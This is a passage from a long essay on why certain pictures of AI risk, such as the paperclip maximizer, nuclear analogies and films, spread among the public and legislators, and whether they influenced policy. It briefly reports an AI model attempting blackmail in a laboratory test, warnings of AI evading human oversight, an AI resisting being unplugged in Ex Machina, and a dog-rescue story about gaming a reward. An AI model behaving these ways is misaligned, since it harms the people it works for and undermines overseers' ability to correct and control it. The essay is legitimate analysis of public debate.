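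The paperclip thought experiment comes out ahead on most rows, but these factors explain its spread less well than that suggests. The preference for threats can help explain why warnings spread better than reassurances, but not why this warning spread better than others, because a technical statement that mentions the same deaths has the same advantage. People remember odd ideas best when the oddity is small, and turning people into paperclips is a large departure from the ordinary. Norenzayan and colleagues cite a count showing that people in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* turn into animals far more often than into lifeless objects.

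It is even harder to explain why the mannequin story did not spread as well. It is at least as strange as the paperclip story, arguably creepier and just as deadly, so theories of memory, threat and emotion all suggest it had a fair chance. Only the research on retelling clearly suggests that the paperclip story would spread better, because everyone has handled a paperclip and can name it in one word. Anyone retelling the mannequin story would also have to explain that the machine was trying to make people happy and had mistaken the mannequins for people.

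The row on retelling fits what journalists wrote in 2014, but this is weak evidence because they may have copied the example accurately from Bostrom's book rather than simplified it.

### Communities, money and famous supporters

On LessWrong, a joke about paperclips marked the person making it as a member. Such jargon circulates among people who already understand it, so it can last for years without being memorable to anyone else. Berl and colleagues describe a similar process with accents, which come to mark group membership partly because outsiders find them hard to imitate. LessWrong users kept the paperclip example in use until outsiders came across it.

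Funding helps examples spread by keeping people in a field long enough to repeat them. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on AI safety. Over the following decade the foundation Open Philanthropy spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing risks from AI. Grants like these pay for researchers, conferences and courses, which helps explain why the public hears about AI risk at all. They don't explain why people chose paperclips over mannequins as an example, since the same organizations could have used either.

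Famous supporters bring an audience, as Musk did for the shoggoth. Pictures may also prompt famous people to speak out. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes a claim that the paperclip example "motivated" Stephen Hawking and Musk to voice their concern.

Berl and colleagues measured the effect of a speaker's prestige by varying the accent. Each participant heard one story in Received Pronunciation, the prestigious British accent, and the other in a rural accent from south-west England or the American South. The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a statement by about 16%, a much smaller effect than that of the most memorable types of content. It helped most with plain statements and those about everyday social contact. By analogy, a famous name should improve recall of the technical statement more than recall of the paperclips. But an accent conveys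 only a little prestige, and participants had to listen to both stories. Outside a laboratory, a celebrity's main effect may be to get people to listen.

Companies have reasons to favour some pictures over others. Brigitte Nerlich, who writes the blog Making Science Public, attributes the early metaphors for chatbots mainly to technology companies, marketing and enthusiasts. Many of these metaphors, such as "assistant" and "collaborator", made the product sound helpful. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to "friend", "tutor" and "assistant" because such words can hide the systems' limits. Critics see a commercial motive behind some alarming pictures too. In an earlier post, Nerlich (2024) quotes the argument that rules modelled on nuclear regulation would not stop anyone from building powerful AI but would "protect tech companies from competition".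 Even if companies benefit, that alone doesn't show that they spread the comparison for this reason, and many people who use it have no commercial interest in doing so.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first shoggoths and Hogarth's essay appeared within five months. Nerlich writes that the paperclip maximizer became prominent around the time chatbots entered public consciousness, and that somebody pointed it out to her at the end of 2022. By then the example was almost twenty years old and as easy to remember as it had always been, but many more people had a reason to talk about AI.

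### How to tell the explanations apart

A change in each picture's share of mentions after November 2022 might separate the two kinds of explanation, but a rise in the number of mentions would not. If mentions of paperclips, King Midas and the gorillas all grew in the same proportion, new interest in AI would be enough to explain the rise. If paperclips gained on the other two, something about the example, or about the people who favoured it, must have helped.

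The history of individual retellings could also help test these explanations. If the psychological theories are right, people who have had no contact with each other should keep and drop the same details. If community ties matter more, each version should spread through those ties, so people who read the same forum or book should repeat the same wording. If the commercial explanation is right, a company should compare AI to nuclear weapons more often when a proposed law would burden its smaller rivals, and less often when the law would mainly burden the company itself.

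Any study of why some pictures spread would also need to include pictures that failed, as the Grimm study did with 21 tales that hardly anyone remembers. People who explain the success of the paperclip maximizer usually look for a property that could have caused it, but almost any vivid example has several such properties.

An experiment could go further by adapting the design of Berl and colleagues. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the paperclip story or the technical statement, and attribute it to either a famous or an unknown person. They would then measure what people could retell a week later and, separately, what they were willing to share. This would show how much the picture and the name each affect retelling and sharing once people are paying attention, but not how many people a famous name reaches.

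### What Americans compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the largest count of public metaphors for AI, gives a different impression from the forums. The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing for technical reasons. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers blocked copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final dataset had 11,790 usable metaphors.

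A program grouped the answers by meaning into about 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20. They also used language models to estimate whether each metaphor treated AI as human and how warm and competent it made AI sound.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No significant change |
| Brain | 10% | No significant change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
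| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie | 4% | No significant change |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No significant change |

The share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34% over the period, and average warmth rose by 41%, but perceived competence fell by 8%. People increasingly described AI as someone who helps them, but not as someone more capable.

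None of the 20 groups is a paperclip maximizer, a shoggoth or a nuclear weapon. Some of the individual answers the researchers printed are warnings, though. One person called AI the biggest threat to our existence "besides nuclear proliferation", and another compared it to a runaway train that might blow up the towns in its path. A third chose the golem of Jewish legend, which would "inevitably turn on its creator and destroy them". Robots from films such as *The Terminator* also came up. The researchers did not count such answers separately, and their method could hide them. The remark about nuclear proliferation, for example, ended up in the "god" group, which has a positive average score for warmth.

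Some respondents made the experts' argument with older pictures. One compared AI to the genie in *Aladdin*: "It does what it is told no matter the consequences." Russell makes the same point with King Midas. Both used familiar stories, which fits Bartlett's finding that people replace unfamiliar material with familiar material.

The reassuring pictures did better. The largest group, "tool", includes calculators, and one respondent described "a computer predicting the next word" that has no understanding, which is close to the stochastic parrot. A few respondents mentioned parrots. Every group except "thief" had a positive average score for warmth, which is some evidence against the prediction that beliefs about hazards will outnumber beliefs about benefits, but the scores are crude. The method rated the answer "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

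The question may also have led fewer people to give warnings, because it asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites people to describe a product they have used rather than a disaster they fear. The paper calls the sample nationally representative, but in the monthly figures fewer than 2% of participants were 65 or older, compared with about one in six Americans, and more than a quarter had a postgraduate degree. The survey also cannot show what changed with ChatGPT's release, because it began six months later.

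Hogarth chose "God-like AI" as a warning, but at least some Americans who think of AI as a god find the idea reassuring. In the survey, the 141 people who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more than other respondents did and were more willing to use it, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, race and use of AI. The survey cannot show that the comparison caused the trust.

In publicity for the study, a conference report by AIhub lists tool, brain and thief as the predominant metaphors, each at about 10%. This is right for "tool" and "brain", but only 57 people compared AI to a thief, so the report makes that metaphor seem about twenty times as common as it was. It probably stood out because the paper's title mentions thieves and because comparing AI to a thief strongly predicted distrust.

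### News, classrooms and social media

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly list the metaphors in use without counting how often each appears. In a survey of this research for Making Science Public, Nerlich reports that media studies repeatedly find AI compared to a human being, an animal or a force of nature, and its development to a war, a race or a dance. The survey's list of metaphors that have drawn the most sustained academic attention includes the stochastic parrot, the black box, the genie, the assistant and the mirror, but not the paperclip maximizer. Nerlich also found no academic analysis of the metaphors used in AI safety itself, such as "guardrails" and "alignment", so scholars may have overlooked metaphors that warn of AI risk rather than found them to be rare.

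Teenagers' answers resemble those of American adults. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a 2026 study of how pupils describe generative AI, quotes them comparing it to a friend, a psychologist, a brain and a wise person.

Nerlich sees a shift from wonder to criticism in metaphors for AI. She compared a list from August 2024 with one from 2025, both compiled with help from the AI model Claude. The earlier list had many crystal balls, oracles and wizards, and its warnings were mostly vague, such as Pandora's box and the nuclear bomb. The later one included funhouse mirrors, snake oil, "theft-tech" and a doomsday machine that nobody can stop. But she drew the first list from public discussion and the second from academic papers, whose authors are often critics by profession, so the change of source may explain some of the shift.

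The clearest recent success is "slop", a word for the mass of low-quality text and images that people make with AI. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary chose "AI slop" as its word of the year in November 2025, and Merriam-Webster and *The Economist* also picked "slop". Nerlich lists offshoots that appeared within weeks, including "slopwashing" and "Slopper Barons". The word is short, negative and slightly disgusting, traits that help a word spread according to several of the psychological theories. It also names something already familiar to social media users.

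## Pictures of AI risk in hearings, debates and speeches

Metaphors can influence policy on a new technology at five stages, according to *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. For example, they can affect what people invent. Some scholars think that calling electric cars "computers on wheels" kept engineers interested in the early 2000s, after General Motors cancelled its own electric car. Metaphors can also affect who studies a technology. Comparing software code to legal texts helped legal scholars work on code. And they can put an issue on the regulatory agenda, as vivid accounts of injuries did for the campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers.

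When officials choose between measures, a metaphor can make some options seem natural. Calling AI a "product" makes product safety law seem to fit, although that law may miss risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. Metaphors can also affect how legislators write laws and how judges apply them. People suing the makers of AI image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some critics replied that the programs are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement. Most of these examples are scholars' interpretations of past events, and Maas doesn't estimate how large the effects were.

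The review sorts its 55 analogies into five groups: what AI is (a brain, a demon), how it works (a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, a judge) and what side effects it has (pollution, catastrophe). Hearings and debates mostly concern the regulatory agenda and the choice of measures, and speakers draw on all five groups. Speakers in the US House of Representatives have mostly treated AI as a strategic asset, while those in the British House of Lords have more often treated it as a possible catastrophe.

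### Nuclear comparisons

On 25 July 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. Russell's written testimony included his cautionary story about Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine". Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, read the remark aloud but drew a more hopeful lesson, that AI could be controlled. People had also thought the Manhattan Project and the moon landing impossible, he said, so "we know how to do big things". The exchange is in the hearing transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

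Two years later Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, used the Manhattan Project to argue for speed. He told a House committee on competition with China that the United States should pursue AI dominance with the project's "fierce urgency", because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. He then asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether this was "a false analogy". Clark called it partly a "dis-analogy", because private companies, not the government, had built the most advanced AI, but he agreed that the United States should keep the energy and computing power at home. Later in the hearing Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, said the panel had highlighted that AI was "the Manhattan Project of our generation", although Clark was the only witness who had commented on the comparison, and he had partly rejected it (House Select Committee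 on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025).

Other nuclear comparisons were more specific. Bengio opposed the open release of powerful models, which lets anyone download and alter them, and quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Blumenthal called the comparison "apt" and said he was reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer. The film *Oppenheimer* had opened four days earlier. Russell then asked the senators to imagine a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, with a label advising customers not to keep more than three ounces in one place. In his example, the label wouldn't free the company from liability if somebody bought several pounds and made a bomb.

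Russell also used nuclear power as an example of what good regulation requires. He said reactor designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years. The standard later rose to once in a million years and then once in 10 million, which was possible because engineers understood the materials and designs. He said AI researchers are only at the "infant stages" of understanding their systems that well.

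In the House, Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said that controls on nuclear exports had worked fairly well because a very small group of people held a well-defined set of technologies. He didn't say that AI meets this condition, and he warned that export controls alone would not be enough to hold back China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that lax regulation of nuclear power may have led to an accident, which then led to excessive regulation, and that the country lost a source of energy it now needs for AI. He concluded that modest federal rules now could prevent an overreaction later. In the Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

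Officials and witnesses have used nuclear history to support a control agency, a race with China, limits on open models, liability for developers, light early regulation and emergency switches. Nuclear technology includes bombs, reactors, fuel and treaties, each with its own laws, and speakers can pick the part that suits the policy they want. It is therefore hard to tell which policy a legislator supports just because they compare AI to nuclear technology.

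### Two races

The chairman of the House committee, John Moolenaar, opened the June 2025 hearing by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century" and part of a new Cold War. Most members treated the race as a given and asked how to win it.

Beall accepted the picture and added to it. He said the United States was in two races. The first was a contest with China for commercial, military and political advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. To compete with China, he wanted the government to stop chip smuggling and promote American technology abroad. For the second race, he wanted a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and, if uncontrollable systems seemed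 close, a narrow dialogue with Beijing.

This was a clever way to talk to a committee whose job is competition with China, because members could worry about the second race without giving up the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI risk as thezvi, liked the framing. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, written the following week, he argued that in the race to superintelligence "the default result is that everyone loses", even if America gets there first.

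Members took up the idea to different degrees. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to Beall's meaning when she asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, "including our own", could create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time and asked for written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, agreed with Beall that an AI able to build its own successors was a critical red line, and moments later said that America had to win the race. Torres had already treated superintelligence as the prize in the contest with China, making the second race part of the first.

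### Films, myths and an email from aliens

At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and then a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*. He explained that the clip showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and said this nightmare "should be a wake-up call for Congress". He used it to bring up a bill he was working on, which would require very capable AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans.

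Mowshowitz complained that the clip was not even from *The Matrix*, though he conceded that this kind of thinking "can indeed point towards important things". A bigger problem is that the clip illustrated a different danger from the one Krishnamoorthi went on to describe. He moved straight from the film, in which no government controls the machines, to China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate such AI. But a Chinese government would have to control AI to use it to watch and suppress people.

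Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used a film more precisely when the Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026. He said that people talk about pulling the plug, and he recommended *Ex Machina*, in which, by his account, the AI does not allow that. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard (2026), the official report of Parliament, Baroness Cass urged action before "the genie is out of the bottle". Her genie stands for a mistake that nobody can undo, whereas some Americans in Cheng and colleagues' survey had mentioned genies because they grant wishes too literally.

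Lord Ravensdale, an engineer, used a historical analogy when he opened a Lords debate on AI on 24 July 2023, the day before the Senate hearing. He said that no real parallel existed, but offered the example of the Aztecs, who saw the sails of Hernán Cortés's fleet one day in 1519. He said that Cortés and a few hundred men conquered an empire of millions within months (Hansard, 2023). The conquest actually took about two years, and Cortés had many thousands of indigenous allies. The shorter version makes a better warning about superior intelligence, but the allies matter for understanding how a small, capable group takes over a large society.

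The most successful picture at the Senate hearing was Russell's email from aliens. He recalled Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control, and said that ignoring it was like getting an email from aliens announcing their arrival and replying, "Humanity is currently out of the office." Blumenthal took this up within minutes, saying that we have to be back in the office to answer an email that is really "a siren blaring". In January 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones repeated the story in the Lords and credited Russell. He may not have got it from the Senate hearing, because Russell had already used it in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

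Russell also told the senators the story of King Midas to explain how a machine with a badly specified objective can do harm. None of them mentioned Midas again. This is one hearing, but it makes sense that legislators would prefer the email, because it is about authorities that ignore a warning, which a legislature can correct, while the Midas story describes a problem for engineers.

Speakers also quoted respected writers. Fairfax quoted Dylan Thomas and W. B. Yeats. When the Lords debated superintelligence again on 29 January, the Bishop of Hereford quoted Thomas Aquinas as saying that the most gifted people can have the worst vices as well as the finest virtues. Church Times' *St Thomas Aquinas's teachings on vices and virtues* (2026) reported the line as Aquinas's, but it comes from René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method*. The idea is close to the orthogonality thesis, and peers may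 well have found it easier to accept from a bishop quoting a philosopher than from a computer scientist.

### A warning without a picture

The warning that most shaped the debate of 8 January contained no analogy. In his annual lecture in 2025, Ken McCallum, the director general of the security service MI5, warned that AI systems acting on their own might one day "evade human oversight and control". Fairfax put these words into the formal question that the government had to answer, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Five of the 13 speakers, including the minister, referred to the warning. Baroness Harding said that the fear had come from "the head of MI5 no less", which suggests that McCallum's position mattered to her at least as much as his wording.

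The minister, Lord Leong, said that the warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". Officials who take AI risk seriously often distance themselves from science fiction. Blumenthal told the Senate that "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control" held his constituents' attention whatever he said about AI's benefits. He then insisted that the danger was real and present. Sceptics use the same association to dismiss the warnings. In the 2023 Lords debate Baroness Stowell, who chaired the communications and digital committee, promised that its inquiry would not be blinded by "doom-saying about the imminent collapse of civilisation" or by technology firms' rosy predictions.

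Speakers also defended themselves against comparison with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s and whose name has become an insult for people who fear technology. On 8 January Goldsmith said that nobody could dismiss the scientists who warned of extinction as Luddites, and Baroness Browning said that it was not Luddite to express concern, although nobody in the debate had made that accusation.

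### Comparisons that come with a law

All four senators who spoke in July 2023 compared AI with social media or with Congress's failure to regulate online platforms. Blumenthal said that Congress must not repeat its mistake of delaying. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out that social media had harmed children even though nobody had designed it to. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stressed that the same companies were involved. His "true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI and act as governments, and he wanted Americans to be able to sue them. Seth Moulton also used the comparison in the House to argue against taking away the states' power to regulate AI, and Browning told the Lords that Parliament had learned to deal with the harms of the internet "far too late".

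Legislators seem to like this comparison because they remember the events and were partly responsible for them. They can also accept it without believing in superintelligence, but it offers little guidance beyond acting sooner.

Comparisons with cars and aircraft point to more specific measures. Amodei told the Senate that AI models, like cars and planes, will be useful but can kill if people design them badly, so independent experts should test them before release. Blumenthal wanted the government to enforce rules and help pay for AI's equivalent of airbags and seat belts, though he admitted that "the analogy is imperfect". When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suggested to Clark in 2025 that safety might slow America down, Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had made people more willing to buy cars and that American firms competed on safety, but he didn't mention that federal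 law requires these features.

Harding's comparison was the most detailed. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to review the ethics of research on human embryology, which promised a great deal and frightened many people. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos, at a time when researchers could keep them alive for only a couple of days. The limit has lasted 40 years. Harding asked for a similar inquiry into AI, with philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers, to decide what AI ought to do before anyone discovers its capabilities. Unlike the genie and Matrix comparisons, Harding's gave the minister a specific proposal, which he neither accepted nor refused in his reply.

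Blumenthal also compared the AI business to the Gold Rush, when everybody hurried to the gold and there were few law enforcers to stop crimes. He used the comparison to explain why he didn't expect companies to pause development, as some experts had asked. He closed the hearing by mentioning Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth, and hoped that people would use the new fire productively.

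### The missing paperclips

As of December 2026, general web searches for the paperclip example, using terms such as "Hansard", "Commons" and "congressional hearings", have found no legislator using it. Such searches miss much of what parliamentary databases hold, so a legislator may have used it. Nobody mentioned it aloud in the three sessions below, and nobody mentioned the Terminator or Frankenstein, two older pictures of dangerous creations.

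| Comparison | US Senate, 25 July 2023 | US House, 25 June 2025 | House of Lords, 8 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | None | None | None |
| The Terminator | None | None | None |
| Frankenstein | None | None | None |
| Other films | None | *The Matrix* | *Ex Machina* |
| Myth and legend | King Midas, Prometheus | "Summoning the demon" | Genie |
| Nuclear technology | Manhattan Project, bombs, uranium, reactor safety | Manhattan Project, export controls, nuclear power | Nuclear war, power plant shutdowns |
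| Social media or the internet | Four senators | One member | One peer |

Legislators have heard the idea behind the paperclip thought experiment in other forms. On 25 January 2023 Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told a committee of MPs about a dog in Paris in 1908. The dog rescued a child from the Seine and got a piece of steak as a reward. Soon it was rescuing children every other day, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in. Osborne said AI has the same problem because it meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". The Labour MP Dawn Butler replied that she was "very worried and nervous about AI for that reason", according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

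The dog story illustrates the same failure as Bostrom's paperclips and is easier to present to a committee. Osborne presented it as something that had happened, it takes under a minute to tell, and listeners don't have to imagine a superintelligence. But it also gives them no reason to think of extinction. Butler had asked about bias in AI systems, and after hearing the story she applied its point to existing systems, asking about people trusting AI too much and about police use of AI.

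The idea that training might produce a goal nobody chose has partly reached legislators too. Moran told the House hearing that a modern AI system effectively writes its own rules, whereas in older software a programmer wrote each one. Beall answered that AI systems are "not really built" but grown, and called the process alchemy. Six months later Baroness Foster told the Lords that AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown". She said that as a result not even their developers understand them, which she found "frightening indeed". Both she and Beall used the image of growing to convey how little anyone understands these systems, but neither said that a system grown this way might end up with goals of its own.

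The transcripts don't show why the paperclip example is missing. Politicians may avoid it because it sounds silly and they risk ridicule in a way that a forum user does not. Speakers may also not have needed it, since they could use King Midas to show that a machine can obey too literally, and nuclear reactors or social media to argue for a law.

### Who supplied the words

Some speakers said who had helped them. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support in preparing his speech of 8 January. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited ControlAI's "helpful briefings" for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight. Browning and Clement-Jones both cited material from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, and Lord Camrose mentioned notes from the Lords Library. According to Westminster Brief's *AI safety*,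 the MP who opened the House of Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction*.

Only two of the 13 speakers on 8 January acknowledged ControlAI, but many of the speeches used similar material. Six of the 12 peers who spoke before the minister cited AI researchers or company leaders by name or job title. Speakers repeatedly mentioned Anthropic, and described a laboratory test in which its model attempted blackmail. Cass, who spoke eighth, said she could "discard some of my quotes" because others had already used them. The peers may have worked from the same briefings, or they may have found the same quotations separately, since famous scientists' statements are easy to look up.

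The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement came up three times. Goldsmith read it in full, with its comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, and said that experts had signed it "recently", though it was more than two and a half years old. Ritchie mentioned only that company leaders had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Fairfax stopped after the words "global priority" and added that in his opinion it should be *the* global priority. The full statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leaving them out allowed Fairfax to rank AI above them.

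A quotation in a transcript is good evidence that the speaker, or whoever drafted the speech, knew a picture and found it useful. Blumenthal told the witnesses that their warning had "really graphic content" and that "it ought to give us impetus" to set up a new agency. But he had already called for an agency in his opening remarks, before Russell mentioned the aliens' email. He had read the written testimony by then, so the witnesses may have influenced him, but we cannot show that the email changed his mind.

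It is harder to tell what speakers believe. The blogger lovkush, who collected quotations from the debate of 29 January in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, was impressed that the peers had "done their background reading" and weren't offering lip service. The speeches support the point about reading. Baroness Neville-Jones, for example, said without any analogy that "control is the key issue" and that the alternative could be "a catastrophe for humanity" (Hansard, 2026). She may well have meant it, but a member who had only read a good briefing could say the same.

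Fear is also a poor guide to what a legislator will support. Johnson said the House hearing had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by Rep. Min's office, describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 where the conversation turned to existential fears. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive government data. Another worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had reached a "moral" conclusion, which is nearly the opposite of the usual fear that AI will have no morals.

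The Lords debate on 8 January was a "question for short debate", which ends without a vote, so none of this can be checked against votes. Fairfax had asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, ban its development in Britain and seek an international agreement to prohibit it. Leong, replying as minister, promised none of these. He restated the existing policy that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single bill.

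## From a text to a government decision

Claims that a text changed a government's decision are often hard to prove because the official may already have been moving toward that decision, as with Blumenthal's call for a new agency.

Political scientists use process tracing to examine whether one event led to another. They break the claim into steps, look for evidence of each step, and check how well rival explanations fit the same evidence. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, described several kinds of test in a 1997 guide for students. A "hoop test" is a condition that an explanation must meet to survive. If an essay led to a minister's decision, for example, the minister or an adviser must have known about the essay beforehand. An explanation that fails the test is ruled out, but passing proves little, since ministers know about many essays that they ignore. A memo in which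 the minister orders a review because of the essay would be "smoking gun" evidence. It would nearly prove that the essay led to the decision, but its absence would prove little, because ministers seldom write such memos.

Both tests follow from a rule of probability. If H is the claim that the text influenced the decision and E is a piece of evidence, then

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)

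Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, that a text influenced a government decision. Evidence that is eight times as likely with the text's influence as without it raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds at 1 to 4, however striking it is.

Each case below is assessed on whether the official encountered the text, whether they said it mattered, whether a decision followed, and what else could explain the decision. Evidence of influence is strong if the text demonstrably prompted a step that led to the decision. It is suggestive if officials probably knew the text and the decision fits it, but other causes would explain the decision about as well. It is weak if nobody has shown that the official knew the text, if no decision followed, or if the decision was already under way.

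### "God-like AI" and the British taskforce

In mid-April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in which Ian Hogarth called for governments to step in. On 18 June the British government announced that he would chair its Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses.

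Officials almost certainly knew about the essay. It had been one of the newspaper's most read stories, and they vetted Hogarth closely enough to agree that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. But no minister is known to have cited the essay as a reason for choosing him.

The essay can't have led to the taskforce, because the government had announced it in March. The taskforce had an initial £100 million when Hogarth took over, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023). His appointment didn't lead to the summit on AI risks that Britain held that autumn either, since a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023), mentions the summit as already planned.

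The essay might still have affected the taskforce's purpose. In April the government stressed that the taskforce would help Britain build and adopt foundation models, and by June it was stressing safety research. But in between, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI in public, the heads of three leading AI companies visited Downing Street, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Any of these could have changed the emphasis, and they probably reinforced one another.

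It might also have affected the choice of chair, though Hogarth had other qualifications. Tech Monitor notes that he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018 and had founded a start-up and a venture capital firm. The government had modelled the new body on its Vaccine Taskforce, which the venture capitalist Kate Bingham had led during the pandemic. Officials who wanted to repeat that success would have looked for a well-informed investor, and few investors in Britain know AI as well as Hogarth does.

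The appointment suggests, but doesn't prove, that officials had read the essay and taken it seriously, because a government that considered the idea science fiction would have been less likely to appoint someone who had just written that AI could destroy the human race. If the essay had an effect, it was to help Hogarth into government rather than to persuade an official already there. The government didn't adopt the demand in the essay's title to slow down the race. On taking the job, Hogarth instead praised a plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety".

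The phrase "God-like AI" also came up at a US Senate forum on AI. This is weak evidence that the essay had influence there, because no decision is known to have followed and the phrase could have come from elsewhere. Critics of social media had for years quoted the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and "godlike technology".

### One sentence and the Bletchley summit

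The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May 2023. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Leaving out remedies made the statement easier to sign but also makes its influence harder to trace, because it contains no proposals to compare with later laws or summits.

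Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded within about a day. He said that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement in full but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk right now. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", though the text doesn't mention extinction.

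Sunak therefore encountered the text, cited it as a reason for concern, and made a decision eight days after it came out. Few texts on AI have a better record on the first three questions.

The fourth question is harder to answer. On 24 May, six days before the statement was published, Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street. The official account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. All three men later signed the statement, so Sunak had heard the warning from some of its most important signatories before it was published. He had also raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan a few days before the meeting. Eight days is very little time to plan an international summit and win American support for it, which suggests that officials had started work before 30 May.

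The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the statement helped prompt the summit. It may have made it easier for Sunak to talk about extinction without sounding eccentric, because he could attribute the idea to hundreds of experts. UKTN similarly quoted the statement in its report on Hogarth's appointment to explain why the taskforce's work was needed. Government papers could settle the question by showing whether anyone in Downing Street had proposed a summit before 30 May.

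### "Situational Awareness" and a new Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages. He argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and that many copies of such a model could then speed up AI research and soon produce superintelligence. He predicted that the US government would have to take charge, because no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep its secrets from Chinese spies. He compared the resulting government project to the Manhattan Project.

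That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give the necessary supplies the highest priority rating.

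The resemblance is obvious, and the essays had reached people close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who had recommended them on social media in September. But no commissioner is known to have said that the essays mattered, or even that the commission discussed them, so the argument for influence rests on timing and similarity.

When two texts are similar, a historian looks for details that the later writer is unlikely to have found elsewhere. The commission could have got the Manhattan Project comparison from other sources. Samuel Hammond, an economist, had called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in May 2023, and American politicians have made the same comparison about energy, cancer and much else. The commission's job is to study competition with China, so it didn't need Aschenbrenner to suggest a race either. Its recommendation deals with contracts and supplies and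 includes none of his more distinctive points, which were that the labs have to guard their models against theft, that AI will soon automate AI research, and that nobody yet knows how to control the result.

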